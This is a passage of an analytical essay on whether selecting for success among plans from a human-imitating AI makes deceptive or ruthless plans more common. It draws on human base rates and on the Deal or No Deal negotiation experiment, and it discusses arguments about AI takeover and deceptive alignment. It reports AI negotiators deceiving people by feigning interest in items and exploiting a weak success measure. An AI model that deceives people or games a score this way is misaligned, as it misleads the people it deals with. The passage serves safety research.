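In 2010 the Science Museum in London commissioned an online survey that asked British adults how many white lies and how many big lies they tell on an average day. *A Few Prolific Liars* (Serota and Levine, 2014) reanalysed the answers of 2,980 people. The averages were 1.66 white lies and 0.41 big ones, but these averages are not typical, because about four in five people reported no big lies.

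Serota and Levine looked for the limit of ordinary lying by removing the heaviest liars from the data, one level at a time, until the remaining answers fit the pattern that rare, independent events produce. This put the cutoff at five lies a day. The 9.7 per cent of people at or above it told 2.86 big lies a day, while everyone else told 0.15, or about one a week. These figures imply that a tenth of the population tells roughly two thirds of the big lies. *The Prevalence of Lying in America* (Serota, Levine and Boster, 2010) reported a similar result from an earlier survey, which asked 1,000 American adults about their lies over 24 hours. Sixty per cent reported none, and 5 per cent of the sample told almost half of the total.

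All this relies on people telling the truth about how often they lie. A Dutch experiment that Serota and Levine cite provides some evidence that they do. People rolled a die in private and could earn more by misreporting the result. Those who had admitted to more lies in a survey also reported higher rolls (a correlation of 0.39).

The respondents' idea of a big lie only partly matches the definition of ruthlessness used here. About two thirds counted hiding who they had been with from a partner as a big lie, and half counted calling in sick when they felt fine. Calling in sick this way is ruthless under the definition because an employer would object if they knew, but it costs the employer only a day's wages.

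A rate per day is also hard to apply to an imitator, which produces messages. HealthDay, a health news service, reported on a later study in which about 630 people recorded their lies every day for three months. Three quarters of them consistently told two lies a day or fewer, and about 6 per cent averaged more than six. Markowitz (2022) notes that the participants were university students, so the exact rates may not carry over to other people. Lies made up 7 per cent of the participants' communication, and almost nine in ten were white lies. The rest, which were serious lies, made up a little under one in a hundred communications, and that is still several times the one in a thousand assumed earlier.

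Stable differences between people explained about 58 per cent of the variation in that study, and the rest came from individuals behaving differently from day to day. Choosing honest demonstrators should therefore lower the base rate considerably, but not to zero.

### Corporate fraud

Official records contain only the frauds that came to light. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, to estimate how many frauds go undetected. About a fifth of large listed American companies used Andersen when the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, and all of them had to find another auditor. The new auditors had strong reasons to look for old frauds, as did investors who bet on falling share prices, and journalists. The study counts only frauds that began before the scandal, so the extra scrutiny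 cannot have deterred them.

Suppose Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies. Any surplus of exposed frauds among them must then come from the closer scrutiny, and

share of frauds normally detected ≤ rate exposed at other companies / rate exposed at former Andersen clients

The two sides would be equal if the scrutiny had exposed every fraud at the Andersen clients. It presumably missed some, so the true share of frauds normally caught is lower than the ratio. The ratio ranged from 0.29 to 0.52, depending on how the researchers measured fraud. Their best estimate is 0.33, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45, which means that about two frauds in three normally stay hidden.

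By most measures, exposed misconduct involves between 1 and 4 per cent of large companies at any time. After correcting for undetected cases, Dyck and colleagues estimate that 10 per cent of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year (interval 7 to 14 per cent). Their estimate for misstated accounts of any kind, excluding clerical errors, is 41 per cent.

The estimate would be too high if Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest. Earlier studies that compared them with similar companies found no such difference, and the US Supreme Court overturned Andersen's own conviction for obstructing justice. A more serious problem is that intent is rarely proven in court, because companies almost always settle these cases before a verdict. The researchers therefore call what they measure alleged fraud. Their definition also includes failing to disclose information.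 In one case, shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for not disclosing that much of its revenue depended on price-fixing, which resembles the manufacturer who says nothing about faulty brakes.

The data come from large American companies between 1997 and 2005, but other work has found a similar range. *Fraud Power Laws* cites estimates that between 10 and 22 per cent of firms misreport each year. It also finds that the largest fifth of detected misstatements that inflated income account for 92 per cent of the money misstated. A base rate that counts every fraud equally is therefore a poor guide to expected harm, because most frauds are much smaller than the few largest.

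### Attempted coups

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, count a coup attempt when soldiers or other members of the state's elite openly and illegally try to remove the country's leader. They count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They originally counted 457 attempts, about half of them successful. By 2023 the updated dataset contained 491, or about four per hundred country-years (one country observed for one year). Powell and Thyne have since added a tentative entry for an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced substantial revisions to the data.

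The definition leaves out a good deal of ruthless conduct. It excludes plots that were never acted on, because newspapers often miss them and governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. It also excludes self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes powers the constitution does not allow. When Powell and Thyne checked 1,259 alleged coups from earlier lists, more than 800 failed to qualify. Some were rebellions or protests from outside the state, and for 171 they could not confirm that anything had happened.

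The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* uses wider categories and lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026, of which 281 are conspiracies. The remaining 880 still far outnumber Powell and Thyne's 491, and the few extra years can hardly explain the gap. The choice of definition can nearly double the rate, even for an event as conspicuous as a coup.

### Why no single base rate exists

Four coup attempts per hundred country-years is a rate per country, and the rate per person is much lower. If each country has a hundred people in a position to lead a coup, about one in 2,500 of them leads an attempt each year. Among all adults, the share is close to zero. Corporate fraud figures have the same problem. A company that commits fraud this year also makes thousands of honest decisions, so far fewer than 10 per cent of its plans are ruthless, even though at least 10 per cent of companies have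 at least one ruthless plan if the allegations are sound.

How common ruthless plans are depends as much on the situation as on the unit. Powell and Thyne's data contain 23 coup attempts in Bolivia and none in Mexico. Military regimes account for less than 6 per cent of the country-years but more than 22 per cent of the attempts. They have roughly one attempt every six years, compared with about one every thirty-three years for regimes with a dominant party. Companies start more frauds during economic booms, when investors watch less closely and managers gain more from cheating.

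A good imitator responds to such differences. If the prompt describes a general whose president is about to dismiss him, the relevant base rate is the one for generals in that position. Idi Amin faced dismissal when he overthrew Uganda's president in 1971. The worldwide average would be badly misleading, and so would a rate taken from the general's first twenty years of service.

People tend to ask for help with plans when the stakes are high and the obvious approaches have failed, and they may also be most likely to turn to deceit in those situations. If so, p is highest where users apply the most selection, and measuring it on a random sample of ordinary tasks would underestimate it for those cases.

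The measured rates also describe only plans that somebody acted on. A plotter who thinks a coup will probably fail doesn't attempt it, and an accountant who expects an audit keeps honest books, so people abandon many ruthless plans before anyone can record them. An imitator trained on finished actions learns from data that leaves those plans out. An imitator trained on private brainstorming, which includes ideas people later reject, would start from a different and perhaps higher rate.

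### Learning from actions and learning from text

If an imitator learns from recorded actions, such as all the keystrokes of a firm's employees, the data will include deceit like falsifying an invoice, whether or not anyone discovers it. The recordings may still understate how common deceit is, because people tend to behave better when they know they are being watched.

Large language models learn mostly from text that people chose to write, and writers, including historians and novelists, prefer unusual events. There may be thousands of articles and several books about a colonel's attempt to overthrow the government, but almost nothing about the thousands of days on which he went to work and obeyed his orders. On the other hand, frauds that nobody discovers don't get exposés.

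An invented example shows how the two biases combine. Suppose that ten of a hundred companies commit fraud and three of the ten get caught, which is close to the rates that Dyck and colleagues estimate. Journalists write fifty articles about each scandal and one about every other company. Fraud is then the subject of 150 of the 247 articles, or 61 per cent, although only a tenth of the companies are fraudulent. The other 97 articles include seven that describe undiscovered frauds as honest businesses doing well. Because most of the frauds are mislabelled in this way, any evidence in the text about whether fraud pays is also distorted.

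An annual report is deceptive if it misrepresents the company's real finances, but most annual reports appear without the private ledgers. A model that has read a million reports has learned what they look like, but much less about how often managers who see bad figures publish good ones. It can learn that mainly from documents that show both the private facts and the public statement, such as court judgments, leaked emails, investigative journalism and novels about crooked financiers. Most of these documents exist because somebody lied, so a model that is given ledgers with bad figures and told to write the report may treat deceit as far more normal than it is among real managers.

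These biases may not cancel out. A rate measured among people is at best a first guess for an imitator trained on text. It would be better to sample several thousand plans for the task from the imitator and have someone read them.

### Describing a ruthless plan and carrying it out

Premise 1 concerns plans that somebody will use. An output counts if a user is going to follow it, or if software will carry it out, for example by sending an email or making a payment. A crime novel's chapter about a poisoning doesn't count, whether a novelist or an imitator writes it, because it is written as fiction and not as a plan for someone to use.

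A good imitator also distinguishes between kinds of document, so when the prompt asks for a bid for a public contract, it should write what bidders write, however many thrillers it was trained on. Ruthlessness in fiction makes ruthless plans more common in its bids only if it misidentifies the kind of text it is continuing. Prompts that describe a spectacular success make this mistake easier. For example, the pitch that won the largest contract in a firm's history could appear in a sales manual or as an exhibit in a bribery trial.

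Descriptions of ruthless plans also usually leave out the details that made the plans work. A newspaper may report that a company bribed an official but not explain how the company knew which official would take the money. An imitator that knows only the newspaper version may not satisfy premise 4, unless it can work out the missing details from what it knows about procurement and banking.

### Total control over humanity

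The most extreme ruthless plan is to take control of everyone, and its frequency among humans is zero. Cohen and Hutter base their case that imitation is safe on this fact. They add that very few people who had such control would accept human extinction, so an advanced imitator that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would be imitating humans badly in both respects. They conclude that anyone who predicts such a catastrophe needs a rigorous argument for every step.

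Cohen and Hutter devote most of their November 2025 paper in *AI Magazine* to answering six attempts at such an argument. One is Krueger's, described earlier. Another comes from a 2022 short story by the essayist Gwern Branwen, in which an imitator comes to believe that its recent outputs belong to the origin story of a superintelligent AI. Such stories end with the AI taking over, so the imitator continues the story by taking over.

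Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator would not normally form this belief, since the hypothesis that ordinary people wrote its data is both simpler and true. Somebody could induce the belief on purpose, as the makers of a program called ChaosGPT tried to do. But the imitator would then be copying a human author, and human authors don't know how to take over the world, though they can outline a strategy that works inside a story. If a computer carried out the character's actions on the internet while somebody wrote such a story, the world would survive, whether the writer was a person or an imitator of that person.

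The remaining four arguments suppose that the imitator contains something with its own goals, or believes that such a thing exists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, suggested in 2008 that the part of a predictor that decides what to think about might seize resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part has only ever affected the computation around it, so it has no reason to believe that its choices affect the outside world. In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a model able to simulate human planning must itself contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that working out a plan does not carry it out. For example, a simulated plan to manufacture computers by sending emails produces no computers unless something sends the emails.

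Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised the possibility that a predictor might model its data as a broadcast from distant intelligent beings, who could insert well-timed errors to serve their own ends. Cohen and Hutter think a predictor would use a simpler model that leaves the beings out. The last argument adapts Hubinger and colleagues' account of deceptive alignment, in which a planner hidden in the network imitates people during training and pursues its own goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter respond that the network must also contain a part that works out what a human would do. During training, the planner only approves that part's output, so training should gradually replace the planner with something simpler. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

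The central argument met a different objection after a reader posted Cohen and Hutter's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2024. A commenter pointed out that no human has ever controlled humanity because none has been able to, so there are no data on what people would do if offered such power. Some, the commenter argued, would surely take it. The reader replied that few people want that much. Someone with ten million dollars will seldom risk it to get ten trillion, the reader argued, and people who do gain power usually gain it gradually, among rivals. The commenter thought that well over a tenth of people would take the ten trillion without broad consent if they could, but neither of them offered any measurements.

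The commenter nonetheless agreed that imitators are probably safe, because they will not be powerful enough to be dangerous. That safety depends on limited capability rather than decent motives, so it disappears as soon as the system becomes more capable. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* likewise describes AIs with human-like drives and superhuman capabilities as potentially dangerous.

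For a plain imitator in ordinary human situations, the objection changes little. The data contain no successful world takeover to copy, whatever the reason nobody has managed one. The reason becomes important when the imitator meets an opportunity that no person ever had, because it must then extrapolate from what people did with smaller ones. The record on a national scale isn't encouraging, since plotters inside the state have seized a country's government and held it for at least a week about 245 times since 1950. Cohen and Hutter's argument does not exclude an imitated coup, or an imitated fraud on the scale of Enron, because their standard covers only total control followed by extinction.

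It also offers less protection against a large plan made of steps that people already take. People have forged documents, bribed officials and put allies in charge of ministries, so an imitator has examples of each, though perhaps nobody has combined them in a particular way. Suppose a scheme has ten steps, and people in the relevant position take each one a tenth of the time. If the choices are independent, the chance of the whole scheme is one in ten billion, and a plain imitator will in practice never produce it. But if a system chooses every step from the top-scoring tenth of options, and the ruthless option always scores highest, it will carry out the scheme every time, using only steps that people take.

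Cohen and Hutter do not claim otherwise, because their argument is about pure imitation. They contrast models trained to be as human-like as possible with reinforcement learning agents and other long-term planners, which are trained to be as competent as possible. They consider these planners a real extinction risk, and advise regulators to restrict them and treat imitation learners more leniently. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a penalty for moving away from an imitator is enough to make reinforcement learning safe. Best-of-n fits neither category neatly, because the model is still a pure imitator but each plan it outputs is used only if it beats the others. Regulators who followed the advice would have to look at what happens to the plans after the imitator writes them.

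## Whether ruthless plans succeed more often

Premise 2 compares the success rate of ruthless plans with that of ordinary plans for the same goal, and almost no study of people measures both. By Powell and Thyne's count, for example, about half of the coup attempts since 1950 succeeded, but nobody has counted how many colonels sought power lawfully and how many of them succeeded. That figure alone therefore doesn't show that a coup is a good way to gain power. Most of the evidence concerns ruthless people, violent movements or competitions in which some competitors cheat, and the results are mixed.

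### Ruthless people at work

Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities*, contacted American graduates who had filled in a personality questionnaire at college or business school about 14 years earlier. The questionnaire measured several traits, including disagreeableness, a tendency to be quarrelsome, callous and selfish, and often manipulative. The 457 graduates in the first study reported how much influence they had at work, whether they could reward or punish subordinates, and how high they stood in the hierarchy. Graduates who had scored one standard deviation higher on disagreeableness had 0.045 standard deviations more power, which was indistinguishable from zero (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.14). The same increase in extraversion went with 0.25 standard deviations more power. In a second study, of 214 other graduates and 540 of their coworkers,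 the effect of disagreeableness was 0.02. The effect was not significantly larger in either study in harsh, political workplaces, where one might expect bullies to thrive.

The second study also suggests why disagreeable graduates didn't end up with more power. They intimidated people more, and people who intimidated others had more power (a correlation of 0.21). But they were also less generous and considerate, and generous people had more power too (0.36), so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

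For selection among plans, this breakdown matters more than the overall result. A person's habits go together, so someone who bullies rivals tends to neglect allies too. But a procedure that scores plans one at a time can keep a plan to intimidate a single rival and be generous to everyone else. The correlation of 0.21 doesn't prove that intimidation works, since having power can also make people behave worse, but it is consistent with ruthless acts helping people succeed even if ruthless people gain no advantage on average.

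The graduates were about 38 years old on average, and most were presumably still some way from the top of their organisations. All worked in or came from American institutions. Anderson cautioned that the results do not directly cover electoral politics, although he suspected disagreeable politicians would struggle to keep their alliances together (Medical Xpress, 2020).

Studies of darker traits found similar results. Landay, Harms and Credé (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, combined 92 samples and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective in the role. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was "nothing to suggest every executive suite is staffed by psychopaths". *Narcissism and Leadership* found that narcissists lead no better than others but become leaders more often, which their extraversion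 explains. O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior*, pooled 245 samples with nearly 44,000 people and found that psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) were both associated with worse job performance.

Psychopathic and narcissistic people do slightly better at becoming leaders than at leading effectively. To become a leader, a person has to impress whoever makes the choice. The gap is small, but it is what premise 2 would predict when success is measured by an audience's approval.

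### Rebels and repeated games

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) compares methods more directly, using 323 political campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns achieved their goals 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. If violence stands for ruthlessness, the success ratio of violent to nonviolent campaigns is about one half, and selecting successful campaigns would make violence rarer. The book attributes the difference mainly to nonviolent campaigns attracting far more people, since large, varied crowds are more likely to win over soldiers and officials.

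Critics have objected that movements may choose peaceful methods where the regime is already weak, so the two groups may not have faced the same odds. Kadivar and Ketchley pointed out in 2018 that many uprisings classed as nonviolent included riots. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that only about a third of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded over the previous decade, though violent ones had done much worse. The categories also only loosely match the definition of a ruthless plan. A general strike is nonviolent but still coerces a government, and the comparison leaves out coups, which need a few well-placed insiders instead of a crowd. Coups succeed about as often as the nonviolent campaigns did, if success means holding power for at least a week.

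Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod tested deceit and cooperation by inviting game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against one another repeatedly. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. They score 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player scores 0. In a single round, defecting scores more whatever the opponent does.

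The first tournament had 14 entries and a program that moved at random, and each match lasted 200 rounds. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod published the result and held a second tournament, which drew 62 entries, and Tit for Tat won again. Of the top fifteen programs in the second tournament, only Harrington, which came eighth, was ever the first to defect. Axelrod then simulated what would happen if successful programs became more common from one generation to the next. Harrington did well at first by exploiting weak programs, but declined once these died out.

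How long a relationship has to last before cooperation pays is easy to work out. Suppose that after every round there is a chance w of another one, so that a match lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Against Tit for Tat, the expected totals are

always cooperating: 3/(1 − w)

always defecting: 5 + w/(1 − w)

defecting and cooperating in turn: 5/(1 − w²)

With these payoffs, cooperating with Tit for Tat earns more than constant defection when w is above 1/2, and more than the alternating strategy when w is above 2/3. Cheating Tit for Tat therefore earns less than cooperating in any relationship expected to last more than three rounds.

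A victim who can leave is harder still to exploit. If the victim leaves permanently after one defection and both players then score nothing, the defector's total is 5, and cooperating is better whenever w is above 0.4. That protection disappears if the defector can find a new victim every round, because each one yields another 5 points. Leaving therefore deters defectors only when they cannot easily replace their victims, for instance because other players hear about the defection.

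### Scores that people can raise directly

Harrington had to exploit opponents who could hit back, but a teacher who alters answer sheets does not, since the pupils may never know. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt looked for such teachers in Chicago, using pupils' answers to every question of a multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000. They checked for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and for suspicious patterns of answers, such as a block of identical answers across many pupils, or pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. The two signs were only weakly related across most classes, but sudden jumps were far more common in the classes with the most suspicious answers. From the size of that excess, they estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms a year.

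To let them check, city officials then retested 117 classes three to four weeks after the official test and kept the answer sheets under guard (Jacob and Levitt 2002, *Catching Cheating Teachers*). A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year on the test's scale, and the average reading gain across the city that year was 14.3 points.

| Classes retested | Gain in reading, official test | Gain in reading, retest |
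|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers, no unusual gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains, normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths together) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The 28.8 in the first row is weak evidence that cheating classes make the largest gains, because a large gain was one of the reasons for suspecting them. The loss of 16.2 points on the retest is much better evidence of how much cheating raised scores, since honest classes with large gains lost nothing in reading. Cheating apparently added the equivalent of more than a year's learning to the score. But the cheating classes in the second row did not get near the top, because they had learned so little that altered answers only made their results look normal.

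Jacob and Levitt knew of only one occasion in the previous decade when the city had disciplined anyone for this kind of cheating. They also found that cheating increased under pressure. From 1996, the city put schools with low reading scores on probation and made some pupils repeat a year if they failed the test. In classes one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the rate of cheating on a given subject test by 0.43 percentage points and the repeat-year policy raised it by about 0.65, from a baseline of 1.1 per cent. Classes one standard deviation above average, which were at little risk from either policy, showed no significant change.

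In sport, success is measured as a time or a distance, which a banned drug may improve directly. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018) describes an anonymous survey of 2,167 athletes at the World Championships in Athletics and the Pan-Arab Games, both in 2011. Each athlete thought of somebody's birthday. If it fell in the first ten days of a month, they answered whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, they answered whether they had knowingly doped in the past twelve months. Nobody else could tell which question an athlete had answered. About a third of athletes would get the birthday question and half of those would say "yes", so about a sixth of all answers would be "yes" even if nobody had doped. The researchers could estimate the doping rate from how far the share of "yes" answers exceeded a sixth.

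Surveys estimated that 43.6 per cent of athletes at the World Championships and 57.1 per cent at the Pan-Arab Games had doped. Official tests at the same events caught 0.5 and 3.6 per cent, according to *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*. In *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) allow for athletes who guessed or ignored the instructions, and still put the minimum at 30 and 45 per cent.

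Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden figures*, used a different anonymous method at the same two events and got much lower estimates, 21.2 and 10.6 per cent. They add that most other estimates for elite sport lie between 0 and 25 per cent. Ulrich and colleagues reply that this method also put dietary supplement use at 8.6 per cent, when other studies find about 70 per cent. The method required athletes to keep a running count of true statements in their heads, and they may have lost track.

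Even the highest estimate of doping doesn't show that doped athletes win more often. Ulrich and colleagues suggest that other surveys found less doping because they covered national or regional events, where competition is weaker. Doping would be more common at a world championship if it helped athletes qualify, but also if athletes started doping only after they qualified. The survey does establish that most dopers are still uncaught long after the race.

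Selection can also reward bad methods that nobody adopted in order to cheat. Smaldino and McElreath's *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) models a population of laboratories that test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. A laboratory that puts more effort into each study makes fewer false discoveries but finishes fewer studies. Journals publish mainly positive results, and the laboratories with the most publications are the likeliest to found new ones, which copy their methods with small random changes. If W is the chance of detecting a true effect and e the effort per study, the chance of a false positive is

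W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

With W at 0.8 and e at 75, the false-positive rate is 5 per cent, and about 36 per cent of positive results are false. Over the generations, effort falls towards its minimum of 1, where the false-positive rate is 67 per cent and about 88 per cent of positive results are false. Adding replication studies and penalties for failed replications slowed the decline in the model but did not stop it.

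Careless laboratories are not ruthless by the definition used here, because they aren't deceiving anyone on purpose. The model is still relevant because its selection step depends only on the number of publications. A laboratory that invented its data would save even more effort, and that step would not penalize it.

### When the advantage appears

A simple formula explains much of the disagreement between these findings. Let h be the chance that a ruthless plan passes the test if nobody discovers the deceit in time, and d the chance that somebody does discover it before the measure is read. Suppose that discovery always means failure. If ordinary plans succeed with probability b, then

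success ratio = h(1 − d)/b

The ratio is above one when d is less than 1 − b/h. If undetected ruthless plans succeed half the time and ordinary ones 10 per cent of the time, ruthless plans keep their advantage unless inspectors catch at least 80 per cent of them. If ordinary plans succeed 45 per cent of the time, catching 10 per cent of ruthless plans is enough to remove the advantage.

The difficulty of honest success and the timing of exposure therefore both matter a great deal. Exposure after success has been measured does not enter the formula, however severe the consequences. Fear of prison in ten years may deter an embezzler, but a procedure that keeps whatever makes money this year gives no weight to that risk. Both conditions favoured cheating by the Chicago teachers. Those with weak classes had little hope of honest success, and nobody looked for altered answers until the test was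 over.

Repeated dealings help honest plans only if the measure of success includes those dealings. Axelrod added up the points from whole matches. If he had ranked the programs by their first round only, those that defected at once would have come first. Coworkers also deal with one another for years, so by the time Anderson and colleagues measured power, the graduates' coworkers had had plenty of time to find out who was unpleasant and stop helping them.

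Victims can lower h by leaving, but only if they know about the deceit and have somewhere else to go. A customer can change suppliers after one bad delivery. Pupils in a cheating class may not know what happened to their answers, so they can't withdraw their cooperation. People living under a new military government know what happened but can't simply choose another government.

The human evidence suggests that ruthless plans are likely to have an advantage when they can raise the measure of success directly, the measure is read once and early, the people they harm cannot respond in time, and honest success is rare. It doesn't support a general rule that ruthless plans succeed more often. Many automated tests of plans have most of these features, because a quick and inexpensive score makes it practical to test thousands of plans.

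### Averages and the top of the ranking

Most of the studies above report averages, which can mislead when selection keeps only the best plans. As the earlier bell-curve example showed, plans that do worse on average can still get most of the highest scores if their results vary more.

In a later prisoner's dilemma tournament, held in 2004, a team from the University of Southampton entered 60 programs that could recognise one another by their opening moves. When two of them met, one sacrificed its own score so that the other could collect 5 points a round. They defected against outsiders. Southampton's programs took the first three places and many of the places near the bottom, so the team's average score would not explain why it won.

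The same applies to Chicago. According to The Chicago Reporter, cheating accounted for no more than 10 per cent of the rise in test scores between 1993 and 1999 and had no appreciable effect on the citywide results. But Jacob and Levitt's estimates for single subject tests imply that cheating classes were heavily concentrated among those with the most extreme scores. By their broadest criterion for suspicious answers, 2.1 per cent of all classes both cheated and scored in the top fifth, which means that about 10 per cent of the top fifth cheated. The shares were 21 per cent in the top tenth and 36 per cent in the top twentieth. If the base rate was about 2 per cent, the amplification factor in the top twentieth was about 17, close to the cap of 20 for a selection of that size.

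This probably overstates how much an ordinary ranking would favour cheats. The scores rank classes by a sudden gain followed by a poor result the next year, a pattern that singles out cheats. Ranking by the gain alone would put more good teachers near the top. The estimated base rate is also too low, because the method missed most moderate cheating in simulations. When Jacob and Levitt altered three answers for a quarter of a class, the method caught the change only 4 per cent of the time. With the narrowest criterion for suspicious answers, the share of suspicious classes in the top twentieth falls to 22 per cent, which is still about ten times the base rate.

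A small correlation can also hide a noticeable difference at the top. Suppose disagreeableness and power both follow bell curves, and the correlation between them is 0.14, the upper end of Anderson and colleagues' interval. Someone two standard deviations more disagreeable than average would be about twice as likely as an average person to be among the most powerful 1 per cent. At their central estimate of 0.045, that person would be only about 1.3 times as likely. Their data are compatible with both figures and with a slight disadvantage for disagreeable people. A sample of a few hundred graduates includes too few people at the very top to decide between these possibilities.

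Better evidence would come from examining winners and a random sample of entrants with equal care. By the odds rule, the success ratio is the odds of ruthlessness among winners divided by the odds among all entrants. If 30 per cent of entrants and 60 per cent of winners are ruthless, the odds are 3/7 among entrants and 6/4 among winners, so the success ratio is 3.5. An anonymous doping survey could measure this ratio by also asking athletes whether they had reached a final. The comparison is easier for an imitator, because a developer can read the top-scoring plans alongside a random sample from the same batch.

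### Three tasks

When firms bid for a public contract, the panel usually reads each bid once, before any work begins, and only one bidder wins, so honest bids rarely succeed. A forged reference only has to go undetected until the panel decides. If the panel phones the bidder's earlier clients, d is high and forgery is a poor plan. In a simulated tender, nobody makes that call unless the developer has built it in, so d may be zero and forgery looks far better than it is. But if a firm bids to the same city every year, and success is measured by its income from the city over ten years, one discovered forgery could lose it nine years of business.

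Proving a theorem is close to the opposite case. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a formal proof, and flattery and threats have no effect on it. The check is immediate, and passing it is almost the same as having a proof. Deceit should therefore have a success ratio near zero, and selection should make it rarer. The exceptions are flaws in the checker and misstated theorems that have trivial proofs. These matter most for very hard problems. If an honest attempt succeeds once in 100,000 tries and an attempt to exploit a flaw succeeds once in 1,000, the success ratio is 100. If a human referee checks the proof instead, a persuasive proof with a hidden gap might also pass.

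A quarter's sales fall in between, and whether deception raises or lowers them can depend entirely on when they are counted. Suppose that misleading customers doubles the number of sales, that they discover the deceit after six months on average, with the same chance of discovery at any moment, and that all of them then get their money back. If sales are spread evenly over the quarter, about 79 per cent of the deceptive ones still stand on its last day. The misleading pitch therefore leaves the company with 1.6 times as many sales as the honest one, and a company that selects pitches by quarterly results will keep it. If the company waits another year before counting, about 11 per cent of the deceptive sales remain, and the misleading pitch leaves it with only a fifth as many sales as the honest one.

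## Experiments that selected winners from imitated behaviour

A direct test of the argument would be to train a model to imitate people, count its deceptive outputs, select for success, and count again. The best-known experiments come close, but each either omits one of the counts or starts with a model that no longer purely imitated people.

### Negotiators copied from people

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), the earliest of these experiments, collected 5,808 negotiations between people hired online. Each pair had to divide a pool of five to seven items, made up of books, hats and balls. The pool was worth 10 points in total to each person, but neither could see how much the other valued each item. They typed messages until they agreed on a split, and got nothing if they failed. People reached agreement 80.1 per cent of the time and scored 6.0 points on average.

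A small neural network then learned to predict these conversations word by word, given one player's values. Because it predicted both sides, it could negotiate as one player and simulate the other. Lewis and colleagues found it a weak negotiator that compromised too readily.

Lewis and colleagues added selection in two ways. In the first, best-of-10, the program drew ten possible messages from the imitator at every turn, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the message with the highest average score. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model negotiated with a frozen copy of the imitator and training made the words in high-scoring conversations more probable. After every four of these updates, the model was updated once on the human conversations to keep its language human. When both sides were allowed to learn, the language drifted away from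 anything people would write.

They expected selection to favour deceit. They reasoned that the imitator would probably assign a deceptive message a low probability, because people in the data had generally been honest, but that such a message might earn a high reward. This reasoning is close to premises 1 and 2 of the selection argument.

Lewis and colleagues found that the program deceived its partners by feigning interest in items that were worth nothing to it. In one conversation, the two hats were worth 5 points each to the program, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing. It first asked for everything except the ball. When the human partner refused, it gave up the books, kept both hats and scored the maximum of 10. Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" of this kind but give no count for either the selected versions or the plain imitator, so the amplification factor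 is unknown.

These cases may also not be amplified human deceit, because a mistaken request can look exactly like a copied bluff. A request for books is deceptive only if the player doesn't want books. A small network that tracks its own item values poorly will sometimes ask for worthless items by mistake, and best-of-10 will keep the mistake if the simulated partner then concedes more. The item values are recorded for every conversation, so anyone with the published data and code could separate mistakes from copied bluffs by counting requests for worthless items among the people, the plain imitator and the selected versions.

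Feigning interest takes two messages, one to ask and one to concede. If these are the program's first two turns, selection can make the tactic at most 100 times more common, rather than 10. However, the program squared the imitator's probability for each word and rescaled, which made rare choices rarer before selection began. For example, if there are only two possible words, one with a 10 per cent chance falls to about 1 per cent.

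The scores show what selection did to the negotiations as a whole. Failed negotiations count as zero.

| Version | Its score against people | People's score | Agreement with people | Agreement with the imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator alone | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% | 87.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% | 89.9% |
| Best-of-10 turns | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% | 92.9% |
| Both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 94.4% |

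The version with both kinds of selection outscored its human partners, while the plain imitator did not. But its average score was no higher than the imitator's, because it reached agreement with people only 57.2 per cent of the time. Against the simulated partner, it reached agreement more often than any other version and scored 8.3. Lewis and colleagues explain that it tended to repeat the same demand every turn. The simulated partner usually gave in, but many people preferred to score zero.

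So the hardest selection mostly favoured behaviour that exploited a weakness in the success measure. It also favoured opening a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then making a counter-offer. In the human data, such openings usually came at the end of a conversation, so the simulated partner seldom kept bargaining after them. Real partners found the tactic frustrating. Selection favoured this misleading tactic because of a gap in the imitation, and it probably has little to do with any dishonest person in the data.

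A firm's preference between the versions would also have depended on the measure it used. In completed deals with people, the doubly selected version averaged 8.0 points and the imitator 6.2. A firm that looked only at those deals would have chosen the doubly selected version, even though people walked away from it most often.

Feigned interest is a doubtful example of a ruthless plan, since many hagglers would expect it. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism more than the alarming conclusion. Selection for success, starting from human behaviour, produced deceptive tactics that nobody had programmed, but the harm was only a few points lost in a bargaining game.

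### The same game with larger models

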